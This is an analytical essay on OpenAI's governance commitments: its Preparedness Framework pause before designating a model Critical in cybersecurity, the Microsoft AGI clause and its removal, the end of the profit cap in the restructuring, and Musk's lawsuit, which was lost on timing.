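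According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI preliminarily determined in August that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might have Critical cyber capabilities, and paused some of its training and evaluation. On 18 August it announced that it would slow its training while it adopted new safeguards and updated the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August. On 1 September it designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. Two days later it said it would begin rolling the model out to selected customers.

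At the time of the September report, OpenAI's framework was still the April 2025 version, and the company had not yet added the Critical safeguards to it. In that version, OpenAI says it "expect[s] to further update" the text before any model becomes Critical. This is more a forecast than a promise, so OpenAI didn't strictly break it. The stronger obligation is to halt development until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

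OpenAI can argue that it met this obligation too. It paused, and for Astra it chose measures such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection of the model's weights. The halt clause doesn't require OpenAI to specify the safeguards in the framework itself. It also leaves unclear whether a halt covers only the dangerous model or also the training of its successors.

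Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the measures meet "a Critical standard", because the framework doesn't contain one. OpenAI lists detailed security controls for High models, including independent audits, and gives examples of tests for whether safeguards work, but it had written nothing comparable for Critical models when the pause began. Not For Private Gain argues that the company was improvising safeguards when it needed them. This seems right, although a detailed standard written in 2025 for abilities that no model had yet shown might have been wrong in important ways. OpenAI could have reduced that risk by publishing a provisional standard and revising it as its models improved.

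The August pauses are still good evidence that the Preparedness Framework influenced OpenAI's decisions. The company interrupted valuable work before it had formally classed Astra as Critical, and the framework it uses for SB 53 contains no explicit rule that would have required this. But OpenAI itself decided when the danger was serious enough to stop and when its protections were good enough to continue. When Astra became Critical, OpenAI had not fulfilled its February promise to clarify the disputed wording on misalignment in a future version of the framework, or its August promise to add the new safeguards.

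## The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI can rewrite its safety frameworks on its own, but from 2019 to 2026 it also had a commitment that it could change only with the agreement of Microsoft, its biggest investor. The companies' deal excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most work, from the technology Microsoft could use. OpenAI presented this exclusion, usually called the AGI clause, as protection for its mission. The two companies gave up most of that protection in October 2025 and removed the clause in April 2026.

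### The original bargain

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI needed the money for computing power. Co-founder Greg Brockman wrote in the announcement that building a product to cover costs would mean changing the company's focus, so OpenAI would instead "license some of our pre-AGI technologies" (OpenAI, 2019), with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology, and that the licences were meant to fund the work on AGI.

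In November 2023, VentureBeat quoted a page on OpenAI's website saying that Microsoft, an investor in the company, had agreed to leave AGI "for the Nonprofit and the rest of humanity". Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover AGI, and the six directors of OpenAI's non-profit would decide when the company had attained it. OpenAI would therefore sell its weaker systems to pay for the strongest one, which it would withhold from Microsoft. OpenAI defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This definition comes from its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles that also contains a promise to stop competing in some circumstances.

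VentureBeat asked two lawyers about this arrangement. Suzy Fulton, who advises technology start-ups, thought it unusual to give a board such a decision, but pointed out that these directors owed their duty to the mission and that most of them were meant to hold no equity in OpenAI. Anthony Casey of the University of Chicago saw no legal obstacle, but expected a "big dispute" if OpenAI was sincere about its mission, because Microsoft's interest in profit could conflict directly with it. Casey said Microsoft might have told OpenAI not to worry about that, but this didn't sound to him like how Microsoft would negotiate.

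### AGI as $100 billion of profit

Casey had reason to be suspicious, because in 2023 the two companies had signed an undisclosed agreement that tied AGI to profits. The technology news site The Information reported the agreement in December 2024, and *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), reproduces the wording. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the agreement added this test to the usual definition, so a system also had to outperform people at most commercially valuable work.

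The 2023 profit test is a sensible term for an investor. OpenAI had capped what its early backers could earn, and under the test Microsoft would not lose access until OpenAI had systems that could generate enough profit to pay those backers in full. But the test has little to do with keeping AGI for humanity, because a system could be far more capable than any person and still fail it if competition kept its price low.

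The test was also open to dispute, despite its specific $100 billion figure, because it required only the *ability* to generate the profits. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, but it could have tried to show that ability with a forecast.

The private test didn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's website, since the non-profit's board may have been responsible for applying it. But anyone who read on the website that the board would decide couldn't have known that the decision partly concerned investors' returns.

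### The panel of October 2025

By 2025 the clause was causing friction. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by OODA Loop, OpenAI executives, including Altman, believed they were close to being able to declare AGI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark, and Microsoft was pushing to remove the clause. Windows Central mentions claims that OpenAI planned to declare AGI prematurely by releasing a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Only OpenAI could make the declaration, and according to Fortune (2025), people saw this as possible leverage for ending or changing Microsoft's rights.

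The companies announced new terms on 28 October 2025, together with OpenAI's corporate restructuring, which Microsoft supported. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent expert panel would now have to verify the declaration. According to OpenAI (2025), Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 and include models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Piedmont Exedra (2026), reporting from the trial of Musk's lawsuit, also describes the post-AGI rights as added in 2025, because the initial agreements had given Microsoft no interest in OpenAI's technology after AGI.

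In October 2025, six months before the AGI clause was removed, Microsoft gained rights to any AGI OpenAI might develop. Before October, it had no such rights, at least according to OpenAI's public account. From October, a verified declaration that OpenAI had reached AGI would mainly have changed the financial and commercial terms on which Microsoft used it.

The panel protected Microsoft much better than it protected the public. It could reject a premature declaration of AGI by OpenAI, which Microsoft feared. But the published terms gave the panel no power to act if OpenAI built AGI and never declared it. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* also criticised the companies for not saying who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use.

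Billions of dollars depended on AGI under the two companies' contract, but neither chief executive seemed to think much of the concept. A few months earlier, Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term", and Nadella had dismissed the idea of a company awarding itself an AGI milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

### The removal of April 2026

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon. In a joint statement with Microsoft the same day, OpenAI (2026) said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it remained the same. This was probably accurate, but the companies replaced the terms two months later.

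OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the AGI clause, which OpenAI had once presented as a protection for humanity, while settling a dispute about cloud computing. Microsoft was concerned that OpenAI's plan to sell products through Amazon's cloud could violate their contract, and Altman and Nadella negotiated the new terms personally, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. Microsoft had been considering legal action, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026), a Financial Times report.

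OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2025) announced the two sets of terms, and their partners also published versions. Together, these show what happened to each right that had depended on AGI.

| | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Exclusive until AGI; access through 2032 either way | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
| Microsoft's access to research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | OpenAI is winding down transfers, except what Microsoft needs to sell products |
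| Where OpenAI can sell | Access for developers only through Microsoft's Azure cloud until AGI | Any cloud, though products normally launch first on Azure |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until the panel verified AGI | The same share through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | 20% of its revenue from selling OpenAI's models | None |

(The Irish Times has Microsoft keeping its licence after 2032, but both companies' announcements have it running "through 2032".)

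OpenAI's April announcement does not mention AGI. Willison relied on a single phrase, which makes OpenAI's payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", to conclude that the clause was gone, and the press reported its removal the same day. OpenAI and Microsoft had no obligation to draw attention to the removal, but OpenAI had spent years telling the public about the clause and then left readers to infer that it no longer applied.

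### What each company gained

OpenAI can now sell through Amazon and Google, and it will pay Microsoft less. Reuters could not verify a report by The Information that the cap on these payments is $38 billion. AI Magazine's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn in New Deal* gives an estimate that the cap will save OpenAI $97 billion through 2030. OpenAI said it now had "the independence to build and scale globally on our own terms".

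Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue from OpenAI's models, and a declaration of AGI can't stop OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty," a person familiar with Microsoft's position told the Financial Times, adding that the company no longer had to fear OpenAI triggering the clause. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI at the time of the restructuring and remains a major shareholder, so it recovers part of what it conceded whenever OpenAI does well.

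OpenAI and Microsoft (2026) said that greater predictability would help them build AI platforms at scale while leaving both free to pursue new opportunities. These are convincing business reasons. A date is a much better basis for a payment than an event that neither side can define, particularly for a company preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI also cited "delivering the benefits of AI broadly", and selling through more cloud providers may well help a little with that. But neither company explained why OpenAI no longer needed to keep AGI from its largest investor, which had been the purpose of the clause.

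### Why the public had no say

OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their contract, without Microsoft breaking it or OpenAI reinterpreting it. The public had no right to object, and most people could not have read the terms, even though OpenAI's website had named "the rest of humanity" as a beneficiary.

Microsoft was in a far stronger position. Piedmont Exedra reports that, besides its licence, Microsoft had the right to take part in "major decisions" at OpenAI that affected its commercial use of the technology. Microsoft could have gone to court if OpenAI had declared AGI too early, but it would have had no reason to complain about a late declaration, and nobody else had a contract to enforce.

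The non-profit was the closest thing the public had to a representative. Its board could have insisted on keeping the clause, and its duty to the mission gave it a reason to. But it also controlled the company that wanted the new deal. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, nearly all the non-profit's directors also sit on the for-profit's board. The same people therefore have to consider whether a concession to Microsoft is good for both the business and humanity. They may do so conscientiously, but no separate body is involved in the negotiations that could refuse.

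The board's membership also changes, and a promise that relies on the judgment of particular directors lasts only as long as they stay on the board. In early November 2023, six directors would have decided whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. Only two of them, Altman and Adam D'Angelo, were on the board three years later.

### A trigger worth billions

Even if the companies had kept the clause, its trigger would have been a problem. OpenAI's definitions of AGI had varied widely. In the 2019 announcement, AGI was a system that could master more fields than any one human. The Charter compares AI with people at economically valuable work, the 2023 contract added profits to the definition, and in March 2025 OpenAI described the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness". This description may be the most realistic, but it would not work as a contractual trigger,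 because a contract needs a particular day on which the rights change.

The money at stake made it harder to get an honest answer about whether OpenAI had reached AGI. The reported cap and the estimated saving imply that OpenAI would have owed Microsoft about $135 billion through 2030 under the October terms. If the panel had verified AGI when half of that was still to be paid, OpenAI would have saved more than $67 billion. These figures are uncertain because they depend on unconfirmed reports and a revenue forecast, but even a tenth of that saving would have given OpenAI a strong reason to conclude that its latest model was AGI, and Microsoft an equally strong reason to disagree.

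An independent panel is a reasonable answer to this conflict, but it would have needed a definition of AGI to apply and would have had to rule on a question that experts disagree about. The losing side could have challenged the verdict or the choice of experts.

The trigger's financial value also made the clause easy to bargain away. Suppose that a verified declaration would save OpenAI $60 billion, and that both companies put the chance of one at 10%. The clause is then worth about $6 billion to OpenAI, and Microsoft should be willing to give up about as much to remove it, or more if it dislikes uncertainty. OpenAI held the safeguard on humanity's behalf but could sell it and keep the proceeds, so the clause's value to the public doesn't enter the calculation.

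### Whether the public lost much

The clause arguably never protected anyone. A source told The Information that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. If that was right, the account on OpenAI's website was misleading well before the October renegotiation. The profit test also made the clause unlikely to be triggered early. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* concluded from the test that OpenAI was "more stuck with Microsoft than the reverse".

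The clause was also narrow. It kept AGI from Microsoft, but it didn't stop OpenAI from selling AGI, require OpenAI to make it safe, or specify how the rest of humanity would share in it. It offered little reassurance to anyone worried about a single company controlling AGI, because OpenAI could still be that company. The April terms may ease that concern slightly, because Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive and Microsoft will receive less of OpenAI's confidential research.

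But Microsoft took the clause seriously. It pushed for the clause's removal, and the person who spoke to the Financial Times described the end of that fear as one of the gains from the deal. The clause most likely worked as a threat that OpenAI could use to get better terms from Microsoft. That is valuable to OpenAI, but it is not the same as protecting the public.

The public did lose an option. Under the bargain OpenAI described in 2023, the board could have kept an AGI from Microsoft without breaching the licence if it considered the system too dangerous or too important to commercialise. Since October 2025, Microsoft's rights have covered such a system, subject to "appropriate safety guardrails". The published terms don't specify who decides what is appropriate, and the phrase doesn't appear in the April announcement. OpenAI may still be able to withhold a dangerous model by not releasing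 it to anyone, but it can no longer rely on a general exemption for AGI.

This option was worth something only if the board would have used it against a partner whose money and computers OpenAI needed, which was always doubtful. The public therefore probably lost very little from the removal in April 2026, and somewhat more from the extension in October 2025. The clause had mattered most as a reason to trust OpenAI. It let the company take billions from Microsoft while assuring people that the money would not determine who got AGI. By November 2026, the page on OpenAI's structure no longer contained that assurance, though it still described the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

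### What a lasting clause would need

A clause like this can survive renegotiation only if someone outside the deal must consent to changes. Suppose Larkspur, the imaginary lab, takes money from an investor and wants to exclude its most dangerous systems from the deal. It could add an independent trustee as a third party to the contract and make any change to the exclusion invalid without the trustee's signature. The investor could still offer Larkspur a better price for dropping the exclusion, but Larkspur could not accept on its own.

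The trustee would need to be independent of both companies, with a duty to the public, enough money to go to court, and the power to start an assessment itself. OpenAI's expert panel could only respond to a declaration, and it could not veto changes to the contract that created it, so the companies could make it irrelevant before the public learned who was on it. The trigger would have to be testable, such as the ability to carry out a specified kind of research without human help, and the clause's text would have to be public so that others could tell whether the trustee was doing its job.

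Under such a clause, a trustee could block sensible changes or insist on keeping a test that had stopped measuring anything important. Ideally, the trustee would have let OpenAI end Microsoft's exclusivity in April 2026 while refusing to give up the rest, but a cautious trustee might have refused everything. Investors would also demand better terms if an outsider could veto changes to their contract. A lab short of computing power may not be able to afford those terms, and Microsoft might never have signed with OpenAI under such a condition.

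OpenAI has faced outsiders of this kind over a different promise. While planning its restructuring, it decided to leave the non-profit in control after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The attorneys general had legal powers over the non-profit that no member of the public had over the contract with Microsoft.

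## OpenAI's profit cap, its restructuring and the Musk lawsuit

The attorneys general had these powers because OpenAI's non-profit is a charity. In 2019 OpenAI capped what its investors could earn and promised all profits above the cap to the non-profit. In October 2025 it removed the cap and gave the non-profit shares instead. Elon Musk, who had helped to found and fund OpenAI, had already sued over its turn towards profit. He lost in May 2026 because he had waited too long to sue.

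### How the cap worked

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and raised $130.5 million from donors, according to Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter from legal experts, non-profits and former OpenAI employees. By 2019 it wanted billions of dollars for computing power, far more than donors were likely to give. So it set up OpenAI LP, a company that could take investors' money but was controlled by the non-profit's board. Investors and employees had to sign agreements that put OpenAI's Charter ahead of their own returns. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on payouts to investors.

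OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. An early investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If the stake earned $3 billion, the non-profit would get the other $2 billion. If it earned $800 million, the investor would keep all of it.

Investors therefore gave up very little under the cap unless OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable, in which case the public stood to gain a lot. OpenAI's founders thought such profits were possible. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI said that if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe its investors and staff. Altman said in 2020 that AGI might capture all the future value in the universe, which was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have".

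The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI had changed its rules so that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. After six increases, the investor in the example could receive $2.99 billion of the $3 billion, leaving the non-profit about $14 million. After seven, the non-profit would get nothing. Over twenty years, the cap would grow from 100 times the investment to about 3,800 times.

The increases matter less if the money comes quickly. If the stake paid out its $3 billion after only two increases, the non-profit would still receive $1.56 billion. So the revised cap still offered some protection if the company became enormously rich suddenly, but much less if this took a few decades.

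### The plan to end non-profit control

In December 2024, OpenAI announced plans to turn its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The non-profit would own shares in the PBC and run charitable projects in areas such as health care, education and science.

OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, explains why the company wanted a new structure. GPT-3, released in 2020, had needed more than 17,000 times as much computing power as the first GPT model two years earlier. Google planned to spend $75 billion on AI in 2025 and Meta up to $65 billion. To compete with these companies, OpenAI was trying to raise money by offering an unusual kind of stake, which many potential investors declined to buy. The investments it did secure were conditional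 on a prompt change of structure. OpenAI argued that if it fell behind, companies without a charitable mission would control AGI.

In April 2025, a month before OpenAI sent that letter, Not for Private Gain had opposed the plan, arguing that building AGI is not OpenAI's mission. The non-profit's legal purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and building AGI is only one way to do that. A change that helps OpenAI build AGI first can still go against that purpose if the public loses the power to decide how OpenAI uses AGI. The critics also argued that no sum of money could serve the purpose better than control over one of the world's leading AI companies.

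Both sides could quote OpenAI's Charter. It says that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge to be effective, which supports the argument for raising capital, but also that its primary duty is to humanity. The two sides disagree about how much good a well-meaning company does by staying near the front of AI development. Anthropic relied on a similar argument when it dropped its promise to pause, and both companies stood to gain from the argument they made.

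On 5 May 2025, OpenAI gave up its plan to end the non-profit's control. The company would still become a public benefit corporation (PBC), but only the non-profit could appoint the PBC's directors, and it could remove them at any time and for any reason. Changing the mission or selling the company would also require the non-profit's consent.

Critics thought this was better but insufficient. In a follow-up letter the same month, Not for Private Gain (2025) pointed out that controlling directors is different from controlling their duties. The old company's operating agreement put the mission above any obligation to make a profit. By default, a PBC's directors must balance the mission against shareholders' interests, no matter who appointed them. If the non-profit fired directors for favouring profit, their successors would have the same duty and might reach the same decision. The letter added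 that there was no reported case of shareholders enforcing a Delaware PBC's public purpose, more than a decade after the law created the form. The letter was right about the default rules, but a company can modify them in its certificate of incorporation, and the attorneys general later obtained conditions that partly did so.

Despite the reversal, OpenAI planned to remove the profit cap. In May, it confirmed that it was moving to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". Until then, critics had relied on reports that some investors had made the cap's removal a condition of investing.

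### Why OpenAI wanted the cap gone

OpenAI wrote that the capped-profit structure had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but "doesn't in a world of many great AGI companies". If competition keeps any single company from capturing most of the gains, a cap has no vast surplus to redirect.

This is a good argument that the cap had become less important, but a weaker one for removing it. If no company was going to earn enough to reach the cap, keeping it would have cost investors almost nothing, and investors who insist on removing a cap presumably see some chance that it will limit them. OpenAI's other argument is stronger. A capped stake is hard to value, hard to sell and unfamiliar to most funds and employees, so it may put them off even if they never expect to reach the limit. But OpenAI could have simplified the structure in another way, such as by issuing ordinary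 shares and making the company pay the non-profit a rising percentage of very large profits. Investors would have understood that arrangement, although they might have disliked it too.

OpenAI completed the conversion on 28 October 2025. Investors exchanged their profit-capped stakes in the old company for ordinary shares with no cap. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its claim on profits above the cap and received about 26% of the new company, a stake OpenAI valued at roughly $130 billion. It also received a warrant entitling it to more shares if the share price rose more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI did not publish how many shares the warrant covered.

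### The cap and the shares compared

The better arrangement for the non-profit depends mostly on how much money OpenAI eventually makes. The total OpenAI could have owed under all its caps was not public. The table uses an assumed total of $500 billion and shows how much of OpenAI's lifetime payouts to its owners would go to the non-profit.

| Total paid out | Under a fixed cap | Under the cap after ten increases of 20% | With 26% of the shares |
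|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1.4 trillion | $900 billion | $0 | $364 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.5 trillion | $6.9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The first row matches the company's value at the conversion. The second matches the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI was seeking as it prepared to go public, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*. Compared with a fixed cap, shares leave the non-profit better off if the company pays out less than about $676 billion, and worse off if it pays out more.

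The table is simplified. Its zeros are too low because the non-profit also had a capped stake of its own, which it had received for the assets it transferred in 2019. The $2.6 trillion in the last row leaves out the warrant, which would add to it. That figure also assumes the non-profit keeps its full 26%, but this share shrinks when the company issues new shares. If new investors bought a tenth of the enlarged company, the non-profit's share would fall to 23.4%.

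Suppose OpenAI will pay out either $500 billion or $10 trillion. On average, the non-profit gets more money from the fixed cap than from the shares if the chance of the larger sum is above about 2%. With the cap that had grown for ten years, the threshold is about 3%. People who think AGI will be an ordinary, competitive industry should therefore prefer the shares, and people who take OpenAI's early predictions seriously should prefer the cap. This is awkward for OpenAI, which was among the companies predicting that AGI would transform the economy when it gave up the cap.

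OpenAI could answer that the cap would have driven investors away and so made great success less likely. That is possible, but the effect would have to be large for the non-profit to gain from the conversion. If the chance of the $10 trillion outcome was 5% with the cap, the conversion would have to raise it above about 14%.

This arithmetic leaves out some advantages of the shares. The non-profit can sell some of them and spend the money now, whereas profits above the cap might not have arrived for decades, if ever. Its stake was also worth more on paper than the only public bid for the non-profit, a $97.4 billion offer from Musk and others in February 2025 that OpenAI dismissed as a pretext to disrupt its fundraising. And the non-profit kept control of the company. But it gave up the most in the outcome where AGI produces immense wealth, which is the outcome that a charity meant to make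 AGI benefit everyone should care about most.

### The Windfall Clause

Several years earlier, *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, had discussed how a company might escape a promise of this kind. It proposed that AI companies commit in advance to give away a significant part of any extremely large profits. The threshold was set relative to the output of the world economy, so a company that was merely very successful would owe little or nothing. Companies would sign early, while a windfall was still improbable and the expected cost was low.

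The report warned that a signatory might try to escape its promise once it had made the profits. It could, for example, assign them on paper to a parent, subsidiary or sister company that had never signed. To prevent this, the report proposed making the clause a binding contract instead of a pledge and having lawyers draft it to cover related companies. The report also considered whether shareholders could challenge a company in court for giving away profits, and concluded that Delaware law probably permitted such giving.

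OpenAI's profit cap was already binding. Altman told the US Congress in May 2023 that "binding legal commitments" limited what investors and employees could earn. The non-profit was entitled to any profits above the cap, but it agreed to exchange that claim for shares, so OpenAI didn't need to hide profits in another company to escape the cap. The non-profit's board also controlled the company that wanted to remove the cap. Extending a cap to every related company does little good if the organization entitled to the excess profits is one of them.

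A windfall promise would be harder to undo if the company owed it to an independent charity with its own directors and lawyers. That charity could still sell its claim, but it would have no reason to accept a low price to help the company raise funds. OpenAI's non-profit was not independent of the company in this way, so the attorneys general were the only people with a clear right to object on the public's behalf.

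### Musk's claim to enforce the promise

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), though other accounts put the sum at $44 million or $45 million. He sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in federal court in August 2024, after withdrawing an earlier case in state court, and later added Microsoft as a defendant.

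A donation normally becomes the charity's property, and the donor has no general right to supervise its use. Some donors sign a gift agreement that restricts how the money is used, but Philanthropy Roundtable's *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy* notes that courts don't always treat these agreements as contracts and that donors don't always have standing to enforce them. The organisation promotes a model law that would give donors the right to enforce them.

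To get around this problem, Musk first asked California's attorney general to make him a relator, a private person who may sue in the state's name, but the attorney general refused. His remaining option was to show that his gifts had created a charitable trust. In such a trust, the recipient holds property that it must use for a particular charitable purpose, and the person who set up the trust may be able to enforce it. Fortune (2025) reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers expected the case to depend on whether Musk had made such an agreement with his co-founders.

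In March 2025 the judge called that question a "toss-up", according to Local News Matters, and declined to block the restructuring before a trial. But she agreed that using the public's money to turn a non-profit into a for-profit company causes serious and irreparable harm. In January 2026 she rejected requests by OpenAI and Microsoft to dismiss the case, although she found the evidence unclear, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. Musk had made a large gift, had corresponded with the founders for years and could afford a long lawsuit, so he got further than most donors would.

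At the trial, which began in late April 2026, he made three claims:

- OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust.
- They had unjustly enriched themselves.
- Microsoft had aided and abetted the breach.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and was selling the Picassos, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Molo also confronted Brockman with an old journal entry in which Brockman had described launching a for-profit company without Musk as "morally bankrupt".

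OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk's donations came with no conditions and that he had himself pushed for a for-profit company under his control. One of the lawyers, William Savitt, said in The American Lawyer's *Litigators of the Week* (2026) that Musk was the only witness to testify that Altman and Brockman had made him false promises about OpenAI's structure. Savitt was describing a case he had won, but his account points to a weakness in Musk's case. A donor who wants to enforce a condition needs proof that the charity accepted it, preferably in a signed document.

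### A verdict about dates

On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Limitation periods exist because evidence disappears and people need to know when they are safe from old claims. The period generally starts when the plaintiff knew, or should have known, enough to sue. The cut-off dates in Musk's case follow from the time limits and the dates he filed his claims. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the month of each cut-off date, and devtake, a technology news site, gives the day.

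| Claim | Time limit | Filed | Cut-off date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | Three years | 5 August 2024 | 5 August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | Two years | 5 August 2024 | 5 August 2022 |
| Aiding and abetting, against Microsoft | Three years | 14 November 2024 | 14 November 2021 |

Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or that he had not known of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. He said this deal removed the profit cap. That claim is hard to reconcile with Altman's statement to Congress a few months later that profits were capped, or with OpenAI's statement in May 2025 that the capped-profit company "remains in place today". The reported annual increases may explain part of the difference, because a cap that rises fast enough eventually stops limiting anyone, but they would not have removed the cap in 2023.

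OpenAI's evidence on timing was simpler. Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017, and OpenAI had announced the for-profit company in 2019. In 2020 Musk tweeted that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI, and Microsoft's lawyer ended his closing argument by telling the jurors to "just remember the tweet".

The jury was only advisory because a judge decides claims of this kind. Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding the same day, said she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot", and adopted the verdict in a written order on 20 May. The claim against Microsoft also failed.

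Savitt called the verdict "substantive", while Molo called the defence technical. Both descriptions are partly right. OpenAI used much of the same evidence to show that Musk had known about its plans and that it had never promised him anything different, so the jurors may well have believed its account of the early years. But the verdict form told them to stop once they had found the claims late. A finding that Musk knew by 2021 what OpenAI was doing does not show that OpenAI was allowed to do it, and the jurors did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI had breached it, or whether Musk's own conduct should count against him.

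Musk's 2020 post made his position unusually weak, but any donor whose charity changes gradually would find it hard to choose when to sue. OpenAI created a capped-profit company in 2019, licensed its technology to Microsoft, reportedly loosened the cap in 2023 and removed it in 2025. If a donor had sued in 2019, OpenAI could have replied that the non-profit was still in control and entitled to the excess profits. Once the protections were gone, it might argue that the breach began years earlier and the claim was too late.

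### How much Musk wanted

Musk asked the court to undo the for-profit restructuring and to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts. He also wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to give up what he called ill-gotten gains. Reports gave the amount he demanded as $134 billion, $135 billion, $150 billion or $180 billion.

The best-supported figures for Musk's damages claim come from a January 2026 court filing based on the work of his damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan. It estimated that OpenAI had gained between $65.5 billion and $109.4 billion and Microsoft between $13.3 billion and $25.1 billion, for a total of $78.8 billion to $134.5 billion. Journalists rounded the upper total to $134 billion or $135 billion. Fortune (2026) reports $150 billion, and SiliconANGLE (2026) cites CNBC for "up to $180 billion", but neither gives a breakdown. OpenAI's valuation rose sharply between January and May, so these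 higher figures may come from later calculations, but this is a guess.

These sums are roughly 2,000 to 5,000 times what Musk gave because they measure the defendants' alleged gains, not his loss. According to Fortune, the money would have gone to a charitable trust, so the demand was less selfish than it sounds. But the method was open to doubt. According to devtake, the judge told one of Musk's experts that his analysis seemed "devoid of connection to the underlying facts". Wazzan had been testifying in the remedies phase for about an hour when the jury returned its verdict.

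### The appeal

Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). Normally a party can appeal only after the trial court has dealt with every claim, and Musk's antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft were still undecided. On 19 May he asked for a separate final judgment on the charity claims so that he could appeal immediately, and OpenAI opposed the request.

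Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026) reviewed the court record some time after 10 August and found that the judge had not granted the request and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. On 26 November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still reported only that Musk had said he would appeal. The appeal had therefore probably not begun by then, although a filing could have been missed. Some headlines suggest otherwise because Musk's company xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit in a separate trade secrets case. A Texas trial set for March 2027 is also a separate case, about competition law.

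The dispute could also end in a settlement. In July the judge appointed the retired federal judge R. David Proctor to mediate all remaining issues between the parties. A settlement might suit both companies, but it would leave the question about the charity unanswered.

If Musk's appeal goes ahead, it will be difficult to win. The date he learned what OpenAI was doing is a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn a trial judge's findings of fact. Gonzalez Rogers, the trial judge, suggested that this would make an appeal tricky, according to DW. The jury's verdict adds limited protection because it was only advisory. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, told Bloomberg Law (*Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal*, 2026) that such a verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, so the judges would review Gonzalez Rogers's own findings. Even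 if Musk won the appeal, he would most likely get only a chance to argue the merits of his case.

Another donor could argue that the removal of the cap in October 2025 was a new breach. With a three-year limit, that donor would have until October 2028 to sue, unless the court decided that the breach had begun in 2019. The donor would also need to prove that a gift had created a charitable trust, an issue on which Musk never got a ruling. California's attorney general has ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust and doesn't need to have donated to OpenAI. But by the time Musk's case reached a jury, the attorneys general of California and Delaware had let the conversion go ahead in return for promises from OpenAI.

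## OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

The two states' terms are in separate documents from late October 2025. California's document is a signed agreement that OpenAI can't leave on its own. It lets a committee of the non-profit's board stop the release of a model. In September 2026, critics who reviewed OpenAI's compliance found large gaps in what the public knows, but no proven breach. Two months later, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, apparently without relying on the agreement.

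### What OpenAI signed

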